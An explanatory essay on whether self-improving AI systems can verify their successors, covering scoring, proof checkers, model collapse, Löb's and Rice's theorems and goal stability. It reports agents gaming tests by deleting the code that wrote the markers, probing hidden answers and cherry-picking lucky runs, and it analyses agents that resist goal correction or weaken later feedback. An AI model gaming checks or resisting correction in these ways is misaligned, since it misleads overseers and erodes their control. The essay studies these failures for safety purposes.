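One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the scoring function, helped by earlier changes such as deleting invented tool results from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The underlying problem remained, but the scoring function could no longer detect it. Because the system prefers high-scoring parents, it would have been more likely to select this agent as a parent than one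 that had the same number of offspring but hadn't gamed its score. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that gaming was even more common when they didn't.

Later systems let agents change more of the loop. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. This could help it find mediocre agents with excellent descendants. But an agent must not be able to edit the test that scores it, because changing the test may be the easiest way to improve the score.

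Tests also become less useful as AI models improve. According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few per cent of the SWE-bench coding test to nearly all of it in about two years. Once every new version gets almost everything right, the score can't show which version is better, and someone has to build a harder test.

### A proof too long to read

Proof checkers are the strictest external checks. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

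The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. Yet the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They could do this because computers did nearly all of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled without errors, that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the same family of models that helped write the proof. This overlap matters little, because the results came from the checkers, and dozens of other people also compiled the proof.

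With a check this good, a system can go far beyond what people can follow. It can also make many mistakes along the way, since a wrong proof wastes only the time needed to reject it.

Proof checkers can have faults too. In 2026 people found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, partly because AI had become good at finding them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He had just created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof.

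The remaining question was whether the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that means something else, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. In this case the risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that mathematicians had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Experts had checked that statement, and two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly it, so people had to judge the meaning of only a few lines.

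Alpöge's release also includes statements for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. Two of them apply only to zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make them false, because some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0. Including too much in this way would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A clause that excludes too much is more dangerous, because the checker would then accept a proof of something weaker than people wanted.

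A similar mismatch has already appeared on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code, according to the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the post's author counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed would have believed that Lean had checked much more than it had.

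Outside mathematics, defining success is often harder than checking for it. A programmer can state exactly what it means to sort a list, but nobody has a formal statement of what makes one AI model better than another. A self-improving system therefore can't use a proof checker to determine whether its successor is an improvement.

### When a model grades its own answers

Where there is no external check, developers often have a model grade the work. For example, Anthropic used one Claude model to judge whether another had succeeded in its most open-ended coding sessions. Anthropic reports a success rate of 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

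Self-judgement isn't necessarily circular, because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Most people can check a completed sudoku faster than they can solve one. Yuda Song and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They had a model produce many answers and score them itself, then gave more weight to the answers it scored highly. The generation-verification gap is the average true quality of the answers after this weighting minus the average before it. If the gap is positive, the model can improve by training on the answers it scored highly.

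Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of its answers right. When it judges those answers, it accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 82 per cent of the accepted answers are right. The gap between this figure and the original 60 per cent is about 22 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however strict it was.

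Suppose that training makes the model produce only the kinds of answers it accepted, in the same proportions. It is then right 82 per cent of the time. But if its standards as a judge haven't changed, it accepts everything it now produces, including the 18 per cent that are wrong. The gap has closed, and the model has no way of finding its remaining errors.

Song and colleagues saw much the same thing in practice. The gap shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds of self-improvement, and the answers became less varied. Questions about facts showed hardly any gap, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise the correct answer either. Larger models tended to have larger gaps relative to the room they had left to improve.

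Training could improve the judge as well as the writer, which would preserve the gap between them. Song and colleagues tested models much weaker than today's, so their results may not rule this out. But the judge's improvement depends on what it learns from. If it learns from experiments, from running code or from people's corrections, the new information comes from outside the system. If it learns only from its own verdicts, it has no evidence against the mistakes it already makes. It can still improve by thinking longer about each answer or by comparing answers for contradictions, but this helps only with errors that more thought would reveal.

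Using a separate copy of the model as the judge doesn't remove the difficulty, because copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors judge independently, and copies don't, so a unanimous verdict from a hundred of them may be little more reliable than a verdict from one.

### Training on the model's own output

A model that trains on its own output without any check can get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

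A simple example with the normal distribution, or bell curve, shows why this happens. Suppose a system draws 100 values from a normal distribution and fits a new one to them, using their average as the centre and their average squared distance from it as the variance, a measure of spread. It then draws 100 values from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and continues. The values in a sample are, overall, a little closer to their own average than to the true centre, so each fit tends to underestimate the spread slightly. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/100, or 0.99, so after 100 rounds it is about 37 per cent of the original.

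The average overstates how much variance remains, because a few runs that keep unusually large amounts pull it up. In a typical run, only about 13 per cent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The centre also drifts, usually by a large part of the original spread, so the final model is narrow and often centred in the wrong place. Unusual values disappear first, and once a model stops producing them, later generations have no examples to learn them from.

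The standard reply is that the original data can be kept. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but they did not keep getting worse when it was added to the earlier data. Similarly, if every fit of the bell curve uses the original 100 values and all the artificial values drawn so far, the expected variance falls slightly and then practically stops falling.

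| Rounds | Expected variance, only the newest 100 values | Expected variance, all values kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Artificial data can still do damage when the original data remain. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that if even one training example in a thousand is artificial, enlarging the training set may eventually stop helping. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, and argued in a 2025 paper that the most catastrophic versions are unlikely under realistic conditions.

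Collapse is therefore avoidable, but a model that avoids it doesn't necessarily improve. In the last column of the table, the curve stays close to the first fit and never gets closer to the original distribution, because the artificial values contain no new information about that distribution. To improve by training on its own output, a model needs something to select the better outputs.

In a 2026 example from Anthropic, Claude agents looked for ways to make other models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. In 98 per cent of the methods they proposed, the model trained on its own non-sycophantic answers. To get cleaner examples, the agents adjusted the model's internal activity while it was writing. Training the model on its own output worked here because the agents chose which answers to use, and separate tests showed whether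 the result was better.

### Nine agents and one number to raise

The AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026 used an external check for AI research itself. Its subject was whether a weak model can train a stronger one, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

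(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the best possible score is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and submitting results to a server that scored them. They recovered 97 per cent. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

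The comparison isn't quite fair to the human researchers. If they each worked eight hours a day, they had about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' time, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had help from people, who chose the problem and the scoring rule and gave each agent a different, vaguely worded starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less, though still almost three times as much as the researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

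The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- In programming, where the task was to predict whether a piece of code was correct, agents simply ran the code on tests.
- Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose or fell.
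- Some retrained the same model with many different random starting values and kept the luckiest result. If luck typically moves a score by about one point, the best of 100 equally good models will look about 2.5 points better than average.

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to game, and none of them predicted these tricks. When they patched the loopholes, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating, so they don't account for the 97 per cent. But the agents could make unlimited submissions, so they gradually fitted their methods to the test data.

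Results on new data are therefore more informative. The agents' best method, which they had developed on conversations, recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 per cent on programming, about twice the human result. Their second-best method recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made programming performance worse.

When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 78 per cent of the gap on the small models, compared with 97 per cent for the best method. The trial shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on large ones, but it doesn't show whether the best method would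 have worked. The researchers suspect they had not extracted enough useful information from the larger model.

A later experiment went better on a large model. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct bad behaviour in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had developed a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The method needed only about 2,000 training examples.

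Across this later project, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because its current models still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The company also rejected methods that damaged other abilities, but it tested only a fixed list of abilities, so an accepted method could have damaged one that nobody measured.

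## Whether a system can prove that its successor is trustworthy

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every case. A self-improving system that could prove each successor was better than itself would need neither tests nor people to confirm its progress. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out in some detail what such proofs can and cannot establish.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program on this principle. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a second routine that searches for proofs. The programmer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own starting code, whatever is known about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect in future. The machine then repeats a cycle:

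1. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs, giving more time to the shorter ones.
2. Any of these small programs may also write a candidate replacement for the machine's code.
3. The machine checks whether it has just proved that switching to the candidate gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
4. If so, it runs the candidate, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

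Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that it is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The value of continuing includes any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Suppose the present code would earn 100 without any rewriting, a candidate would earn 110 but delete the proof searcher, and another hour of searching would find a rewrite worth 150. Leaving the code alone is then worth about 150, so the machine cannot validly prove that the candidate is better.

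The theorem doesn't guarantee good performance. It compares a rewrite only with further searching by the same machine under the same axioms, so a machine that never rewrites itself satisfies it too. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, a valid proof can still lead the machine to make a harmful change. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever brings the highest reward, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

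The machine may also never find a useful proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore be unable to prove that some good rewrites are good. Some proofs exist but take too long to find. If the small programs are built from 10 possible instructions, one that is 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10^20 of the search time. At a billion steps a second, the search would take more than 3,000 years to run a single step of that program.

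Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits, and that some proofs are easy. For example, the machine could show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a brief interruption without calculating the exact utility of either choice. He adds that a proof in favour of one rewrite covers all the later rewrites it leads to. That is correct, but it makes the proof much harder to get, because the machine must show that its successor's future proofs will be reliable.

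### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal proof system can show very little about the reliability of its own proofs. Let T be such a system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and let □P stand for "T proves P". People who rely on T assume that □P implies P for every statement P. Löb's theorem is that T can prove "□P implies P" only if T proves P.

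The derivation relies on two properties of ordinary proof systems. T can check its own proofs, so whenever T proves P, it also proves □P. T can also combine proofs, so a proof of P and a proof of "P implies Q" yield a proof of Q. The derivation also uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then P." Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences by coding formulas as numbers. Now assume that T proves "□P implies P".

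1. By the construction of L, T proves that L is equivalent to "□L implies P".
2. A proof of L would therefore yield a proof of "□L implies P". It would also yield a proof of □L, because T can check proofs. Combining the two gives a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves that □L implies □P.
3. By assumption, T proves that □P implies P. So T proves that □L implies P.
4. "□L implies P" is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
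5. Since T has proved L, it also proves □L. Together with step 3, this proves P.

The derivation works even if P is false, so if T proved "□P implies P" for every P, it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

### A chain of three successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose agent A acts only when it has proved in T that the action will achieve a goal G. It considers building agent B, which follows the same rule and also uses T. If A could predict everything B would do, it could check those actions one at a time, but then it would gain little by building B. So A has to argue more generally:

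1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action B takes will achieve G.

By Löb's theorem, A cannot prove the second line unless T is inconsistent. A therefore cannot approve B on these grounds, even though B uses the same standard of proof that A uses for its own actions.

A could approve B if A's proof system were stronger than B's. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

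| Agent | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₃ | B, which uses T₂ |
| B | T₂ | C, which uses T₁ |
| C | T₁ | D, which uses T |
| D | T | None by this argument |

The chain ends after three successors. Starting from T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred, but each agent would still be able to prove less than its maker. For example, C can prove that T is consistent, but D cannot. For self-improvement, each successor should instead be able to prove at least as much as its maker.

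The Gödel machine has the same difficulty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its own code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. This matters most for rewrites whose value comes from the further rewrites the new code will make. It matters less for a rewrite that only speeds up the problem solver, because the same proof searcher would keep running either way.

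### Proposed ways out and what they cost

A hierarchy like the one in the table loses some strength with every generation. Another option is to restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean that it may not change some of its code. The machine then cannot improve that code, even if it turns out to be faulty or slow.

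A third proposal changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory and computer science depends, become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves, and it offers two replacements. Löb's derivation uses only a few rules and one self-referring sentence, so any logic that avoids the result must weaken at least one of them, and an agent using that logic gives up a step of reasoning that normally looks safe.

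Probabilistic reasoning is less restricted than proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues described probabilistic reflection, in which a system knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but not exactly.

Probabilistic reflection avoids a paradox by letting a system determine its own probabilities very closely but not exactly. Consider the sentence R, "This system gives R a probability below 1." If the system gave R a probability of 0.9 and could determine this exactly, it would be certain that R was true, so the probability should have been 1. If it gave R a probability of 1 and could determine that exactly, it would be certain that R was false. Under probabilistic reflection, the system gives R a probability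 of 1 and can determine that this number is above 0.99, above 0.9999 and so on, but never that it equals 1, so no contradiction follows. However, no realistic computer could run the scheme.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. The environment must reward what the agent does, not how it computes, and each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also estimate the value of a later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

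They also have to assume that the agent coordinates its separate choices well. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and presses again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If the agent believes the other press is more than two thirds likely to be red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, even though pressing green twice would earn more. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself, so the theorem has to exclude these cases.

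Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the harder problem of how an AI can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful.

Demski and colleagues hope to make their assumptions more realistic with logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are like prices in a market where a bet on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs with limited computing time, and logical induction sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

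Suppose traders can buy and sell bets that pay $1 if a particular distant digit of π is 7. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of those digits are 7s. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell bets on digit after digit and profit without limit, so the price has to settle near 10 cents until someone computes the digit. Traders could exploit consistent errors in the system's predictions of its own later prices in the same way, so the system learns to expect that its later beliefs will be accurate, without having to prove that they will be.

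Logical induction offers a weaker kind of trust, guaranteed only in the long run. The early prices, which serve as the system's probabilities, can be almost anything, and the known method is far too slow to use. Even if a system has accurate beliefs about its later beliefs, that does not show that its successor will act well. A 2023 attempt to build a decision theory on logical induction did not produce a theorem about trusting successors.

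Critics doubt that the obstacle has much to do with real AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that AI succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. In the online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a defender of the research concedes that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that solving the problem would bring safe AI closer, and that people who can build AI may solve it as a side effect. The defender values the problem mainly as a precisely stated difficulty. The critics are right that today's models do not act on proofs, so Löb's theorem does not prevent them from building successors. But a developer who avoids the obstacle by letting a model approve its successor without a proof gives up the guarantee that the successor is trustworthy.

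### Rice's theorem and programs written to be provable

No program can inspect every possible successor and correctly report whether its behavior is safe. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

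No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever erase its backups. Such a checker could be used to solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. For any program Q, one could write a new program that first runs Q in isolation, where it can't touch the backups, and then erases them if Q finishes. Checking whether the new program ever erases its backups would therefore reveal whether Q stops.

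The theorem concerns a checker that has to be right about every program. A developer needs an answer only about the program they plan to run, and they can write that program so that the answer is easy to prove. For example, they could send all the program's commands through a small routine that blocks any command to erase backups. The proof then has to show that the routine works and that nothing can bypass it, however complicated the rest of the program is. The proof checker con-leche is a real program with a formal proof about its behaviour.

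A system could accept only successors that come with a valid proof of the required property. It would reject some good successors, but if its axioms were correct, it would never accept one that lacked the property. Schmidhuber defends the Gödel machine in this way, since it ignores rewrites whose usefulness it cannot prove. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

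For today's AI, the practical difficulties are greater than the theoretical one. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody arranges them to make proofs easy. Many desirable properties, such as not misleading a user, also have no formal definition.

### From Gödel to "self-management is impossible"

People often draw a much broader conclusion from these theorems. They argue that because a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and an AI system is a formal system, an AI cannot verify itself and will always need a person outside it.

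The argument fails because managing a system does not require a proof that all its reasoning is consistent. To replace a failed disk, a system has to detect the failure and confirm that a backup exists, and to reject a faulty update, it has to find the fault. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent it from establishing such facts. A system can also be reliable without a proof of its own reliability. The standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, but arithmetic is still reliable enough for accounting.

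Adding a person doesn't remove the limit either. Someone who certifies T might be reasoning in a stronger system, which cannot prove its own consistency. Or they might trust T because it has worked well so far, but a machine could use the same evidence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds can recognise truths no formal system can prove. Their argument requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which is doubtful given how often people contradict themselves.

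An agent with a fixed set of consistent axioms cannot prove that everything provable from them is true, so it cannot use that claim to certify an endless line of equally strong successors. This rules out one kind of guarantee of stable self-management, but it doesn't show that a system would fail to manage itself or that nobody could have good evidence that it would succeed.

### Statistical tests in place of proofs

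*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The current version and a candidate attempt the same freshly drawn examples. The candidate takes over only if it wins by a margin that a candidate with no real advantage would rarely reach.

Chance errors accumulate over many tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a useless change, about five out of a hundred useless changes will get through. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the total chance of error over the system's whole life and divide it among the tests. With a limit of 5 per cent, test number k might get 5/(k(k + 1)) per cent, which gives 2.5 for the first test, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. These amounts never add up to more than 5 per cent, so the chance that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement stays below 5 per cent, however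 many candidates it tries.

Without such a rule, mistakes are common. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a system adjusted the settings of a numerical program over 40 rounds. When the system adopted every change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5 per cent of the runs included at least one that did not help.

Stricter tests need much more data. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the first test needs about 9,500 examples for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of five percentage points. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 236,000 examples on the first test and about 500,000 on the hundredth, when less of the error budget remains. More efficient tests can use fewer examples, but each further step towards a perfect score tends to need more evidence than the last, because the two versions differ on fewer examples.

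The guarantee also requires that the goal stay the same, that the examples represent the work that matters, and that the system be unable to alter the test, its data or the record of the error budget. No person has to run the test, but a change to any of these needs a separate justification. The guarantee doesn't ensure progress, because a system could satisfy it by rejecting every candidate.

There is little practical evidence so far. In an image-recognition experiment, the procedure adopted one new version and rejected the next, which is too few decisions to measure its error rate. Wu and colleagues also describe two follow-ups from 2026. SEA, by Sengupta, builds a larger agent around such tests but does not prove that the agent is safe when its own changes alter the data it encounters. Safe Harness, by Cai and colleagues, distinguishes failing to produce good changes from failing to gather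 enough evidence for them.

### Changes that damage later learning

A change can improve a system's current results and still make it worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a program that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. A polynomial of degree d can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points. With 1,000 examples, a good fit from a polynomial of degree 3 is evidence of a real pattern, but one of degree 999 can fit any labels, so its perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern. If the program raises the degree whenever doing so improves the fit, the fit becomes weaker evidence that the program has learned a real pattern.

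The VC dimension of a set of rules measures its capacity as the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a guarantee of learning, whatever the source of its data, if and only if there is a fixed upper limit on the VC dimension of all the rules it could ever reach by modifying itself, taken together. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a learner that can choose among endlessly many versions may be able to fit anything, even if each version has only one fixed rule and so has no capacity to fit data by itself.

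The proposed safeguard, Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it passes two checks. The new version must make fewer errors on separate validation data, by a margin that allows for chance, and its rules must belong to a family of limited capacity fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best rule in the family achieves 10 per cent, and each change must gain at least one point, the system can make at most 20 changes. Further progress requires a larger family and usually more data.

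Wang and colleagues assume that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, which is unrealistic for an AI system that affects its surroundings. Large neural networks also learn much better than worst-case theory predicts. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that a fixed network that happens to learn well differs from a system that can keep enlarging itself. A system that exceeds the limit therefore loses the guarantee, but it may still learn.

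Two-Gate also has to stay in place, and a system that can edit its own checks may loosen them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the checks unchangeable, enforcing them from outside the system, or allowing only changes that preserve the same limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which each check needs another to protect it.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the concern to human correction. An agent that can edit how it learns, or which edits it accepts, can keep its short-term performance while weakening the effect of later feedback. Suppose each new version responds half as strongly to corrections as the one before. After ten generations, a correction would have about a thousandth of its original effect, yet scores on existing tasks may not have changed. To detect this, developers would have to give each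 new version fresh corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes.

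## Whether goals survive repeated self-modification

A system that became harder to correct with each generation might still be safe if its goals never changed. Some theorists argue that a capable agent would protect itself from goal drift, a gradual change in its goals caused by long operation, retraining or self-modification. Others argue that any agent would eventually drift, however capable it is.

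### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, which express their goals as numbers, from modification. An agent can only use its present utility function to judge whether to replace it. A future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones, so the change looks bad. In an example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "goal-content integrity".

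A system would not always preserve its goals. One that has run out of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both cases the system still decides by its present goals, which it would achieve even less well if it refused.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show that the argument works for only one of three kinds of agent. Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. If it normally averages 0.5 per step, and each step counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, its total is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 5. The new function raises the total to 10, but the AI no longer has any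 reason to play well, so suppose it would never win again.

| Kind of agent | How it values the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on choosing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how its changed self will choose | 5 | 0 |

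The hedonistic agent changes its goals, and the ignorant agent may ruin its own by accident because it is indifferent to changing them. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goals.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification would do, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on which modifications it has made.

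Because of this stability, a realistic agent would resist its designers if they had given it the wrong utility function and wanted to fix it. If they had built it to learn its goals gradually, it might prefer to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, since that leaves the utility function unchanged.

Real systems cannot calculate optimal policies and will sometimes misjudge the effects of a change. The proof shows that a realistic agent has no motive to change its goals, but not how often it would change them by mistake.

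### Storing goals for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines whether advanced AI could cause lock-in, in which one set of goals stays in control for an extremely long time. Computers can store copies of information in many places and use error correction to detect and repair damaged data. The paper concludes that errors would be extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years. The stored goals could be quite complex, such as making all future decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, or revering a particular religion.

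Situations eventually arise that nobody foresaw when writing the goals. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing whole minds, either detailed emulations of human brains or specially designed AI systems, and asking them about each new case.

Today's trained networks don store their goals in a separate file that a self-improving system could copy into every successor while changing everything else. Training adjusts the same billions of numbers whether a model is learning chemistry or learning to be honest, and nobody can reliably identify which numbers hold its goals. Copying the whole network exactly would preserve its goals, but training the copy to improve it may also change them.

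The meaning of a goal can shift even when its wording stays the same. "Keep the patient alive" was fairly clear until ventilators allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors then had to decide what counted as alive, which the original wording did not specify. A system that learns much more than its makers knew would probably meet many such cases.

A stored mind could help with these cases, but only if it understood the question. The newer system would have to explain its plans to an older, less capable one, which could misunderstand them or be misled. The newer system would also have to follow the answer. Finnveden and colleagues treat storage as a separate problem from interpreting the goals and verifying the loyalty of the AIs that carry them out, both of which look much harder.

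### Selection among AI systems

Goals could also change across a population of AI systems even if no system changed its own. Natural selection requires only that systems vary, that copies resemble their originals, and that some variants leave more copies than others. If one system in a million is a variant that leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the rest, the variant will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations.

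The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve in this way and acquire drives to preserve themselves, dominate and gather resources. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich are not convinced by his argument as it stands, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Dogs evolved too, but breeders decided which dogs reproduced, and many breeders chose tame ones. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, a system spreads by being useful to them, or by seeming to be. Complete self-management would take that decision away from people.

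*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models mathematically when selection would favour AI that benefits people. In the model, an aligned copy of an AI spends some of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. Helping people in general gives an AI lineage no advantage, because its competitors share the benefits, so the lineage gains only if people reward it specifically. For example, copies that share software and hardware can all fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped them.

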